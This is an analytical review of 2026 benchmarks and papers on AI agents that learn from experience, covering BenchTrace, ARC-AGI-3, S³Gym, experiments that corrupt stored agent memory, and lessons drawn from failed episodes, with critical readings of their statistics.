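All of these scores measure what an agent does after learning, but not whether it understood its earlier mistakes. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests that understanding separately, using 1,821 recorded episodes with notes on what went wrong. Of the six environments the episodes come from, four are simulated worlds (ALFWorld, the Jericho text adventures, the BabyAI grid world and the science experiments of ScienceWorld). The other two involve shopping for bundles of products and planning group trips.

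Two AI models annotated each recording, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the failures that mattered most. A model under test then has to answer three questions:

1. **Detection.** Does the agent's performance leave room for improvement?
2. **Localisation.** At which steps did it go wrong?
3. **Diagnosis.** What kind of mistake was it, and what exactly happened?

The overall test for localisation divides the number of steps that the answer shares with the annotation by the number that appear in either, and the result must be at least 0.6. For example, if the annotated failure runs from step 10 to step 19 and the model answers 12 to 21, they share eight steps out of twelve, or 0.67, which passes.

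Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, and each model answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the recordings. The models detected failures about 95% of the time, but every recording contains a failure, so always answering "yes" should score 100%. They did much worse at diagnosis. Even when given the correct steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right category of mistake only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%.

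Some of this may reflect disagreement about what counts as the right answer. The two AI annotators often disagreed too, and on Jericho their agreement about the type of failure was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both tested models are also well behind current models, so 30% is a poor guide to how well today's agents understand their mistakes.

### Does a better diagnosis prevent the mistake?

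BenchTrace then tests whether agents avoid a mistake after seeing a similar one. The harness shows the agent a recording that contains the relevant type of mistake, usually along with some that don't. It then places the agent in a new test, just before the point where an earlier agent made that type of mistake. The failure avoidance rate is the share of tests in which the agent avoids it.

This set-up solves a problem with ordinary task series, where an agent that has learned to avoid a trap may never come near it again. It also counts progress too small to change the final score. On Jericho, Qwen3-32B's score stayed between 23.0% and 25.0% whichever memory method it used, while its avoidance rate ranged from 29.0% to 43.1%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. With a method called MemRL, GPT-4.1's Jericho score rose from 25.5% to 31.0%, while its avoidance rate fell from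 31.3% to 29.6%.

For mistakes in single actions, Huang and colleagues compared how often agents avoided the later mistake with how well the model had answered three questions about the original failure. Agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time when all three answers were right and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Those that found the right steps but misdiagnosed the mistake avoided it only about 21% of the time, a figure calculated here from the published group sizes.

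That figure fits the mug episode, where the agent studied the right failure and drew the wrong conclusion. But it may exaggerate the harm from misdiagnoses, because the calculation pools six environments of very different difficulty. An agent with no memory avoided the target mistake 58% of the time in shopping and 15% in ALFWorld. If misdiagnoses were more common in the environments where agents rarely avoid the mistake, they would look harmful even if they had no effect.

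### Forgetting and negative transfer in BenchTrace

Huang and colleagues also varied how many unrelated recordings came between the lesson and the test. The table gives Qwen3-32B's avoidance rates on Jericho when the lesson came from the same episode as the test. ReAct is the agent without memory. ReMem reasons about its stored memories and revises them.

| Agent | Lesson just before the test | Four recordings in between | Nine in between |
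|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

They conclude from such drops that agents forget early lessons. But ReAct's rate also dropped sharply, and ReAct had no lessons to forget. The tests with nine recordings in between were probably harder, or the drops were due to chance, since the percentages in that column seem to be based on only 11 or 12 cases. EvoTest's advantage over ReAct shrank from 25 points to 8, so forgetting may explain part of its drop, but ReMem's advantage over ReAct grew.

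The evidence for negative transfer has a similar weakness. When the lesson came from a different Jericho game and there were no recordings in between, all six memory methods scored below ReAct's 23.9%. AutoSkill, which collects skill documents, scored lowest at 17.6%, even though it avoided the target mistake most often, in 46.2% of tests. One possible explanation is that agents apply lessons where they don't belong. For example, Huang and colleagues print a reflection from a detective game that describes the restaurant to the north as a deadly trap, and an agent that takes this into another game may avoid useful places. However, all six comparisons rely on the same ReAct result, so they are not independent, and the gap mostly disappeared when more recordings came in between.

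### What other benchmarks isolate

Benchmarks that use a series of tasks differ mainly in how the tasks relate to each other. The descriptions of LifelongAgentBench, Evo-Memory and MemoryArena here are based on those by Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the agent faces | What the benchmark isolates |
|---|---|---|
| LifelongAgentBench | A series of related interactive tasks | Whether skills accumulate |
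| Evo-Memory | A stream of questions and tool-use tasks | How well the agent updates its memory |
| MemoryArena | Sessions of shopping, travel planning or formal reasoning that depend on each other | Whether the agent retains what a later session needs |
| S³Gym | Lenient games followed by stricter ones | Whether free exploration helps in held-out settings |
| Learn2Play Bench | Repeated games with unfamiliar rules | Learning that pretraining cannot supply |
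| BenchTrace | Chosen recordings, then a chosen test | Understanding and avoiding a specific mistake |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Visual puzzle games with no instructions | How efficiently an agent learns a new environment |

The first three benchmarks use fairly familiar kinds of task, so they are closer to ordinary work, but it is unclear how much the model already knew. BenchTrace has the same problem because Jericho and ALFWorld have been public for years.

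ARC-AGI-3 goes furthest in removing prior knowledge. An agent has to work out what the objects do and even what the goal is. In ARC Prize's results for November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, so the benchmark no longer leaves substantial room for improvement. In March 2026, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* had described it as the only general benchmark for agents that still did.

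These high scores depend on how the harness handles the agent's own experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. In more recent results with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

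The effect is not limited to the newest models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes making the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness. Its weights were the same with and without the changes, so a low score had partly reflected how much of its own reasoning the agent was allowed to keep.

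GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. This is compatible with the students' higher peaks in Learn2Play Bench, because that comparison uses the best of two dozen people rather than a typical person. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, where later levels build on earlier ones. A perfect score is excellent evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly, but not that it can use those lessons in a different game.

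## Is experience best kept as a record, a summary or new weights?

An agent can keep past episodes as complete records, as a written summary, or only as changes to its weights. Records preserve every detail but soon fill the context. A summary is short, but it contains only what the agent selected as important at the time. New weights take up no context, but mistakes in them are hard to remove.

On Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues found that complete histories ranked first with Kimi K3 but not with Claude Opus 5, which left the choice between records and summaries unsettled. *S³Gym* compares records and summaries again and adds training. It also withholds the true scores while the agent explores, so the agent must judge for itself what is worth keeping.

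### Seven games with hidden scores

The agent explores each game under lenient rules and then takes tests under stricter ones. "Chess" is chess in name only.

| Game | What the agent does | Exploration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Predicts where pieces will move, each by its own hidden rule | 12 pieces | 22 pieces |
| Minesweeper | Locates mines from number clues | Two extra lives | The first mine ends the game |
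| Nullify | Combines numbers until they cancel out | Shorter expressions | Longer expressions |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | Places plants to hold off zombies | 3 rows of 7 cells | 5 rows of 6 cells |
| Snake | Steers towards food | Collisions have no effect | A collision ends the game |
| Tetris | Drops blocks to complete rows | 10 × 10 board | 8 × 8 board |
| Trust Evolution | Collaborates or cheats over ten rounds | Mostly easier opponents | All opponent strategies equally likely |

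With each action, the agent states the reward it expects. The harness records the real reward but doesn't show it to the agent, which can often tell what happened from the next state of the game. The agent plays 30 exploration episodes, with three test episodes before the first and three more after every third exploration episode. Nothing from the tests enters its memory.

In the history condition, the context contains the raw record of earlier episodes, including the agent's own scores. If the record is too long, the harness cuts off its end. In the summary condition, the model reads the record at the start of each episode and writes a list of tips, which replace the record during play. Seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, played every game under both conditions.

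The training test used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which did not play using histories or summaries. The test therefore shows how training affected that model, but not whether written experience would have helped it more.

### The area above the starting score

*S³Gym* reports average and maximum test scores, along with a measure of sustained improvement. If y(x) is the test score after x exploration episodes, with straight lines drawn between the checkpoints, then

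AUC⁺ = ∫₀³⁰ max(0, y(x) − y(0)) dx

This is the area between the curve and the starting score, counting only where the curve is above that score. A steady climb from 20 to 30 has an area of ½ × 30 × 10 = 150.

The measure depends heavily on the first three test episodes. If an agent learns nothing and its score alternates between 20 and 26 from one checkpoint to the next, the area is 90 when the first score is 20 and zero when it is 26.

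This matters for the most striking contrast in the paper, which comes from Plants-vs-Zombies:

| Model | Area, histories | Area, summaries | Average score, histories | Average score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.4 | 238.5 | 20.7 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 548.5 | 33.2 | 44.0 | 33.5 |

Measured by the area between the learning curve and its starting score, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved ten times as much with summaries as with histories, but its average score was only 1.2 points higher. Most of the tenfold difference seems to come from a gap between the two starting scores. With summaries, an area of 238.5 over 30 episodes means the curve averaged about 8 points above its start. Its highest checkpoint was 26.3, so it started at 18.4 or lower. A similar calculation puts the start with histories at 19.5 or higher. The agent had no experience to draw on at the start in either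 case, so the two scores should have been about the same, and the gap was probably luck.

GPT-5.5's starting scores also differed, at below 30 with histories and probably in the thirties with summaries. But its average score was more than ten points lower with summaries, and its best checkpoint scored 41.3, against 48.0 with histories. Summaries probably did lower its scores, but by much less than a ratio of 16 to 1 suggests.

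### When compression helps

The paper attributes its results to the structure of the games. Summaries should help where a short rule covers most situations, as in Nullify, where the agent can plan backwards towards two numbers that cancel. They should hurt where the right move depends on the exact position, as in Plants-vs-Zombies. GPT-5.5's tips for that game were to produce sun (the game's currency), build an early defence, stall with Wall-nuts and cover the threatened rows. This advice is sensible but too general to determine which row to defend on turn 12 with the sun available. A record of an earlier game at least shows what happened when the agent faced a similar choice.

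To support this account, the paper divides each area by the starting score and counts how many of the seven models did better with each method. Dividing by the starting score makes the comparison even more sensitive to a lucky or unlucky start, so the table also gives a count based on average scores, calculated for this report from the published results. The remaining models tied.

| Game | By area: summaries – histories | By average score: summaries – histories |
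|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3 – 3 | 3 – 3 |
| Minesweeper | 3 – 4 | 5 – 2 |
| Nullify | 4 – 2 | 4 – 2 |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 3 – 4 | 3 – 4 |
| Snake | 3 – 4 | 5 – 2 |
| Tetris | 5 – 1 | 4 – 2 |
| Trust Evolution | 4 – 3 | 3 – 4 |

The paper's explanation fits the first column fairly well and the second much less well. Two of its three examples of games that need exact detail, Minesweeper and Snake, lean towards summaries when judged by average score. Only Nullify, Tetris and Plants-vs-Zombies lean the way the paper predicts in both columns, and none of the margins is large.

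Some differences are too large to be an effect of the measure. In Chess, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.017 with histories and 0.533 with summaries, while Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 0.547 with histories and 0.208 with summaries. Both models played the same game, so its structure can't explain why summaries helped one and hurt the other. Gemini's tips, such as tracking the movement rule of every piece and checking all coordinates, mostly described the task rather than anything learned from playing it.

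The wording of the tips doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. In Minesweeper, Gemini-2.5-Flash's average rose from 0.063 with histories to 0.438 with summaries. Its tips were to open up the areas around zeros, flag cells that must be mines given the numbers, and uncover cells that are provably safe. GPT-4.1 scored lower with summaries than with histories, which the paper attributes to generic advice. But GPT-4.1's tips also included opening up zeros and flagging only mines it was sure of. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 couldn't carry out the deductions that Gemini-2.5-Flash could.

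### Writing a summary once or rewriting it

*S³Gym* tests a fairly favourable kind of summary, because the model writes new tips from the raw record each time. Many agents instead keep revising their existing lessons and throw the records away. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how much this hurts performance. They gave GPT-5.4 a stream of abstract grid puzzles, made it update its memory after each one, and varied what an update could do. The scores are accuracy after 400 updates.

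| What the agent keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lessons, which it may rewrite at each update | 43.2% |
| Lessons, adding only, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons, adding and deleting but not editing | 64.0% |
| Lessons, adding only, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The raw records | 76.6% |

More than three quarters of the gap between the top and bottom rows disappears when the agent writes each lesson without seeing or editing the old ones. Summarising still loses some information, but most of the loss here comes from repeatedly editing old lessons.

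In another experiment with such puzzles, the agent could choose whether to keep a record, delete it or turn several into a lesson. It filled its store of records and wrote few lessons. Agents given this choice generally did better than agents that had to summarise at every step. An agent that could only keep and delete records did at least as well as one with all three options.

Records suit puzzles because each stored episode includes a solution and the tests come from the same families of puzzle, so an agent can often find a close match and adapt it. ALFWorld's household tasks are similar. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that raw records beat every published lesson-writing method they tried on these tasks, with all three models. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the records in its context and 79% with an Agentic Context Engineering playbook.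 On AppWorld, the results were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, 66% with all the records and 74% with a playbook.

Retrying the same task is a different problem because even very specific information still applies. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) compared several forms of memory across attempts at one task. On 51 database questions, written reflections raised accuracy from 49.0% to 60.8% when the harness explored a branching tree of actions, and to 58.8% from the same baseline when the agent made five separate attempts. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and Li and Tao conclude that the benefit of reflection depends on the search method, although the two results with reflections differ by only one question.

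They also tried extracting plain facts, such as where a file is. This did not make the agent more accurate, but it shortened attempts by 19–26% on tasks where the same facts kept being useful.

### Training on self-judged play

To test training, *S³Gym* turned exploration episodes into fine-tuning examples, keeping actions the agent had scored highly and removing or correcting those it had scored low. It updated Qwen3-8B 19 times and, after each update, tested the model on the strict settings with no history or tips in its context.

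| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 0 | 8.7 on average, with a peak of 30 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 after most updates, 0.067 after the last |
| Snake | 0 | 1 after the 8th, 12th and 15th updates, then back to 0 |
| Minesweeper, Nullify, Tetris | 0 | 0 throughout |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 23 | 6 after every update |

The paper calls Trust Evolution the clearest evidence that a model can absorb strategies from its own play into its weights. The score was above zero after 18 of the 19 updates, so something changed. But the model may have learned something as simple as cheating every time. In each round, a player earns 3 for cheating a collaborator, 2 when both collaborate, −1 for collaborating with a cheat, and 0 when both cheat. A player can score 30 over ten rounds only by cheating every time against opponents who always collaborate. The published average and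 area together imply a final score of about 3, which is what constant cheating earns against an opponent that cheats back from the second round. Constant cheating could therefore produce both scores, depending on the opponent.

Zero is also an easy score to beat. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models in the main experiment, averaged 8.2 on this game with histories, about the same as Qwen3-8B after training.

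The untrained model scored zero on most of the other games. The paper suggests that exploration may have produced too few successes to learn from. This is plausible, and the same problem stops GRPO from learning when every attempt in a group fails.

The fall on Plants-vs-Zombies is the most worrying result, because the model lost an ability it already had. The paper offers three possible causes:

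- **Overfitting to the exploration episodes.** This would normally get worse as training goes on. Here the whole loss appeared after the first update and the score never moved again.
- **The difference between exploration and test settings.** The exploration board has three rows and the test board has five. A model that had learned to defend only the first three would leave two rows open in every test, which could produce an immediate and constant loss.
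- **Unreliable self-judgement.** If the model overrated poor moves, training would have reinforced them. The paper's data on self-judgement come from the seven larger models, so they say little about how well Qwen3-8B judged its own play.

Alternatively, the model may have stopped playing properly. The rules allow a turn with no plants, and a model that placed none, or gave answers the game could not parse, might well get the same low score every time. A few of the test games would probably show whether this happened. Training on the same episodes with the true rewards, or testing the trained model on the three-row board, would help separate the other explanations.

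Each checkpoint in the history and summary runs was scored on only three test episodes. The paper doesn't say how many were used for the training runs, but scores such as 23, 6, 1 and 30 suggest there were few, because averages over many episodes would seldom be whole numbers. With so few games, a score of 1 at three scattered checkpoints in Snake could easily be chance, but a drop that recurs at 19 checkpoints is unlikely to be, unless the starting score of 23 was itself a fluke.

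These results apply only to training in which the model copies actions it approved of. Light and colleagues trained on the agent's explanations and left its actions out of the loss, but tested this only on software tasks. It is unknown whether their method would have avoided the fall.

### Better judgement did not predict more improvement

*S³Gym* checked the agents' self-judgement directly by comparing the expected rewards they wrote down with the true rewards for 116,117 actions from 98 runs of the seven larger models. The agent and the verifier count as agreeing on an action if both gave it a positive score or neither did.

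| Game | Agreement | Agent wrongly expected a reward | Agent missed a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

Agreement on Chess was no better than random guessing. The agents did worst where the reward depended on something they couldn't see when they chose a move, such as a piece's hidden movement rule or an opponent's strategy. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because most moves in Snake or Tetris earn nothing, so an agent that never expected a reward would agree with the verifier most of the time.

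The expected rewards were sometimes far off in size as well. After rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, the average error on Plants-vs-Zombies was 0.88. Part of this error may come from the rescaling, since a single extreme guess stretches the whole scale.

In the paper, agents did not learn more from their play when they judged it more accurately. Across blocks of exploration between two tests, the correlation between agreement in the block and the change in the next test score was −0.01. It was close to zero in every game, with a high of 0.07 in Minesweeper. Over whole runs, better agreement went with slightly less improvement.

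The paper concludes that accurate judgement is not enough, because the agent also has to turn that judgement into a better strategy. An agent can know that a move earned no reward without knowing what to do instead, and a Snake player can predict every collision correctly without planning a route that avoids them.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because the test scores are noisy. Each change is the difference between two averages of three episodes, so chance variation could hide a small benefit from good judgement. The agreement measure also records only whether the agent expected a reward, not whether it understood why an action worked. Understanding may matter more, since agents in BenchTrace avoided a later mistake more often when they had correctly answered questions about the original one, though that comparison has its own problems.

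### What happens when someone corrupts the memory?

The comparisons so far assume that an agent uses the experience in its context. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests this by damaging the stored experience and checking whether performance changes. If performance stays the same when the lessons are nonsense, their content cannot have contributed much.

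The experiments cover four memory systems. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory, which is built for teams of agents, supply both records and condensed lessons, while ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. The main tests use ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Additional tests use Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The nine benchmarks include household tasks, web browsing, mathematics and knowledge questions.

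The paper damages records by deleting their content but leaving the heading, shuffling their steps, or swapping them for records of unrelated tasks. It damages lessons by emptying them, corrupting some of their words, replacing them with irrelevant remarks (for example, that literature has various genres), or filling the space with strings of symbols.

Damaging the records hurt agents' performance far more than damaging the lessons did. In ALFWorld, a team using G-Memory and the largest Qwen3 model succeeded on 78.4% of tasks with its memory intact. Replacing human-selected records with irrelevant ones cut the success rate to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols cut it only to 77.6%, one task fewer out of 134. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%, and damaging the lessons still had little effect.

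ReasoningBank's agents performed about as well on WebArena when their lessons were corrupted, irrelevant or made of symbols. These agents had no records, so records can't have distracted them from the lessons. Larger models were better at the tasks but no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

On knowledge questions, however, agents often made little use of either form, presumably because the model knew the answers or could find them without help. The table shows the share of answers that ExpeL got exactly right with Qwen3-32B on two sets of 100 questions, each question requiring several facts. The ranges cover the results for the different kinds of damage.

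| Question set | Memory intact | Records damaged | Lessons damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62% | 63–65% | 63–65% |
| MuSiQue | 48% | 43–47% | 44–47% |

The other exception is harder to explain. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons altogether lowered success on all four WebArena sites, yet a heading followed by symbols apparently worked almost as well as real lessons. The paper suggests that agents respond to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of advice. Chance may also play a part. With 106 to 187 tasks per site, a single success rate has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points. In its developers' own tests, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena by only about 8 points, so losing half that gain could go unnoticed on any one site. The pattern is more convincing because it recurs across several models.

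### Do agents really ignore their lessons?

The difference between records and lessons is probably real, but the experiment exaggerates it because a damaged record can do harm. In ALFWorld, records show the agent how to play as well as what worked, and an agent that copies a shuffled sequence of commands will get stuck. With the Qwen3 team, emptying the agents' own records lowered performance by 6.8 points, while replacing the human-selected records with irrelevant ones lowered it by 30.6 points. Part of that larger drop may come from following bad examples. A line about literary genres gives the agent no example to follow, so the agent can ignore it without harm.

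Corrupting a lesson is also a mild intervention. The paper's example replaces a few words with error markers and leaves the rest readable, so the agent can still read the advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous. Most current models would do that anyway, so the result may show that the lessons were obvious rather than that the agent overlooked them.

Vague content is one of the paper's own explanations. Another is that the model's processing favours other parts of the context. To check this, the paper used the gradients that training would use to estimate how strongly each part influenced the output. The lessons had little influence at any layer, the records had a moderate amount, and the current episode dominated the later layers. But these estimates apply to the moment just before the agent's final action, so they could miss the effect of a rule about where to start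 searching, which would have influenced much earlier actions.

Some of the paper's cases show agents following lessons much too closely. In one, a customer asks how much they will be refunded for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent recalls a lesson that it doesn't need to open an order's details if the total is visible, so it skips that page and gives a wrong answer. Without the lesson, it opens the page and answers correctly. The paper categorised failures on tasks where the agent had succeeded without lessons. For the two smaller Qwen3 models it examined, the lesson had distracted the agent from the customer's request in more than 60% of these failures on every site.

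Other experiments also show that the content of written guidance can matter a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, an expert's instructions made GPT-5.4-mini worse and SkillOpt's made it better, which would not have happened if the model had ignored both. A fairer conclusion is that agents often get little from short, general advice, while specific instructions can change what they do for better or worse.

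A higher score with written lessons than without them does not show that the lessons were right, or even that the agent used them. Developers could check by running the same agent with irrelevant lessons of the same length. Allard and colleagues ran a similar test on Gaia2, choosing lessons at random, and found that most of the benefit did not depend on matching lessons to the task.

Distillation has the same weakness. If the teacher doesn't use the lesson in its context, it behaves just like the student, and the student learns nothing from it.

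The findings also weaken one of the main arguments for text memory, that people can read and correct it. Deleting a bad rule makes an agent safer only if the agent was acting on that rule. Someone who reads a sensible list of lessons may still predict the agent's behaviour poorly, especially if the harness also supplies records that influence the agent more than the lessons do.

### Letting the agent ask for help

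Most systems insert lessons at the start of a task or at every step, whether or not they are relevant. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tell the agent that past experience is available and let it decide when to look. As it reasons about its next action, the agent can write a marker that triggers a search of its memory. The method doesn't change the stored experience or how the agent collects it.

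Tests with seven models and four memory systems, including ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, compared letting agents request experience on demand with supplying it on two fixed schedules. On household tasks, online shopping and knowledge questions, requesting it on demand did better than either schedule in nearly all cases. Agents made more requests on difficult tasks and when their next words were less predictable, a sign of uncertainty. Withholding the experience at those moments lowered performance, and supplying it at random moments did not produce the same gains.

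These results suggest that lessons influence an agent more when it receives them at a decision it is unsure about. They don't show that the agent follows the lessons' content, because the experiment withheld the experience instead of replacing it with something wrong. In principle, the same approach could also make complete records more practical, since the agent would load one only when it needed the detail. But the agent would still have to notice that it needed help, and it may not when it is confidently wrong, like the agent in the mug episode that was quite sure it had found a lamp.

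## Do lessons from one failed task help with the next?

An agent can look up its lessons at the right moment and still gain nothing if they fit only the tasks that produced them. This matters most on tasks the agent can't yet do, where nearly all of its experience is failure. Zhao and colleagues tested this case in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026), which is also the source of the statue episode in ALFWorld. Their agents started with no memory and learned only from failed episodes. The lessons helped them solve some of the tasks they had failed, but seldom improved their results on new tasks in the same environment.

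### Learning only from failures

Write Sₜ for the memory after task t, τₜ for the trajectory, and yₜ for the verifier's verdict, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The memory S₀ is empty, and the update rule is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ if yₜ = 1

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ) if yₜ = 0

The harness uses the verdict to decide which episodes reach the updater U, but never shows the verdict to the agent or the updater. It also doesn't tell them that every episode under review is a failure, so they have to work out whether anything went wrong, and what, from error messages and other observations.

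Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of storing lessons: ReasoningBank's strategies, SkillOpt's single skill document and Evo-Harness's guidance. SkillOpt kept its validation step, which uses real scores, so it had some outside help that the other two lacked. The study used ten models and tested each method with eight of them. Seven of the ten came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and had 4 to 35 billion parameters. The others were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

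Each model first attempted the candidate tasks three times without lessons. Only tasks it failed all three times went into its learning series, so that failures would be common. The held-out tasks were not filtered this way.

| Environment | Methods tested | Learning tasks per model, at most | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | All three | 200 | 134 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | All three | 50 | 100 |
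| WebArena-Verified, four sites | ReasoningBank | 30 per site | 165 in total |
| WebShop | SkillOpt, Evo-Harness | 80 | 80 |

The harness tested repair and transfer separately. To test repair, it had the agent retry the failed tasks that led to each memory change, once each, with the new lessons available. The recovery rate is the share of these retries that succeeded (on WebShop, their average score). To test transfer, it froze the memory at several points in the series and ran the agent once on every held-out task. Transfer is the held-out score with the final memory minus the score with the initial memory, or H(S_T) − H(S₀) for a series of T tasks.

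### The gap between repair and transfer

On ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, agents recovered some of their failed tasks with all three methods, but their held-out scores rose little or fell. Recovering more tasks did not reliably lead to better held-out scores. With SkillOpt, for example, Qwen3.5-27B recovered more ALFWorld tasks than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its held-out score fell. The results below come from the two web environments, with WebShop's average scores multiplied by 100.

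| Environment and method | Model | Held-out score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena forum, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| WebArena forum, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| WebArena shop administration, ReasoningBank | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| WebShop, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop, SkillOpt | GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop, SkillOpt | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |

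Several of these changes amount to only a few tasks. On the forum's 27 held-out tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 15 successes to 13. The 4-billion-parameter model's drop from seven successes to two is more worrying, but it is one of 32 combinations of model and site. Most of those 32 ended at or below their starting score, which is better evidence that the lessons did not transfer well.

A longer series of tasks did not help. Zhao and colleagues gave three models (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.1) 800 ALFWorld tasks each that the model had already failed three times. With Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B's held-out score fell further than in the shorter run, while Qwen3.5-4B's score levelled off with SkillOpt. During these runs, both agents solved some of the source tasks they had previously failed.

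The evidence for repair is weaker than the evidence against transfer. The agent has already failed every source task, so the recovery rate can't fall below zero, and luck alone will raise it. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, three in the selection and one in the series. It still has a 10% chance of solving the task on its next try, even without a lesson. Recovery rates on WebArena ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, which is about what plain retrying might achieve. An agent with useless lessons would also show a gap, because it would recover a few source tasks by luck while its held-out score didn't change.

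### Four errors in lesson writing

Three annotators compared lessons with the episodes they came from and looked for four kinds of error.

In a **false success**, the agent credits behaviour that contributed to the failure. In the statue episode, the agent ran out of steps because it searched all ten drawers before moving on to another type of container. ReasoningBank then stored a lesson that praised this search as systematic and told future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.

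A lesson can miss the reason for a failure or invent one. On a shopping site, an agent had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" under office products. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under home and kitchen, noticed that the name was different, and decided it was close enough. The lesson it wrote was to check the page's category label to confirm the location. The agent had already done this and read the label correctly, but it should have compared the label with the request.

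Some stored lessons drop the conditions on a true observation, which makes them too general or too certain. WebShop's instructions say that an agent on a results page must click "Back to Search" before entering a new search. One agent forgot this, got an error and correctly worked out why. But the stored lesson was that the next action on a results page must be "Back to Search", which would prevent an agent that followed it from ever opening a product.

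When an agent saves a bad judgement as a lesson, the lesson can cause further failures. After one failed telecoms call, an agent wrote that if a customer can't find a setting after three explanations, it should stop and transfer the call to a person. In a later call, a customer asked which buttons to press. The agent had planned to explain, but it remembered the rule and transferred the call with six required actions left. In another, the agent told the customer to look for menu items that were actually the internal names of diagnostic tools, then treated the customer's confusion as grounds for a transfer. The agent cited the rule in its reasoning both times, but Zhao and colleagues did not rerun the calls without the lesson, so it might have failed them anyway.

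The table shows how often the annotators found each error in lessons written with Evo-Harness. The ranges cover ALFWorld, τ²-Bench and WebShop, and one update can contain several errors.

| Error | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False success | 28–30% | 20–32% |
| Wrong cause | 32–44% | 25–39% |
| Lost conditions | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Harmful advice | 33–37% | 23–27% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower error rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, so a stronger model helps. But it still named the wrong cause in roughly a quarter of its updates on WebShop and in a larger share on the other two benchmarks. The highest error rate in the study was 53%, for wrong causes on τ²-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B and ReasoningBank.

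Some of these errors, particularly false success, probably come from the set-up. An agent that doesn't know it failed will look for things it did well. In Ouyang and colleagues' own tests, ReasoningBank's results barely changed as the accuracy of a simulated judge of success varied from 70% to 90%. But those tests included many real successes. When every episode is a failure, each one that the agent mistakes for a success produces a lesson that recommends a failed approach.

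### Correct lessons that don't transfer

Bad lessons are only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct. They tested Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop. Recovery improved modestly in all five configurations, so some of the repairs depended on what the lessons contained. But in four of the five, the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons.

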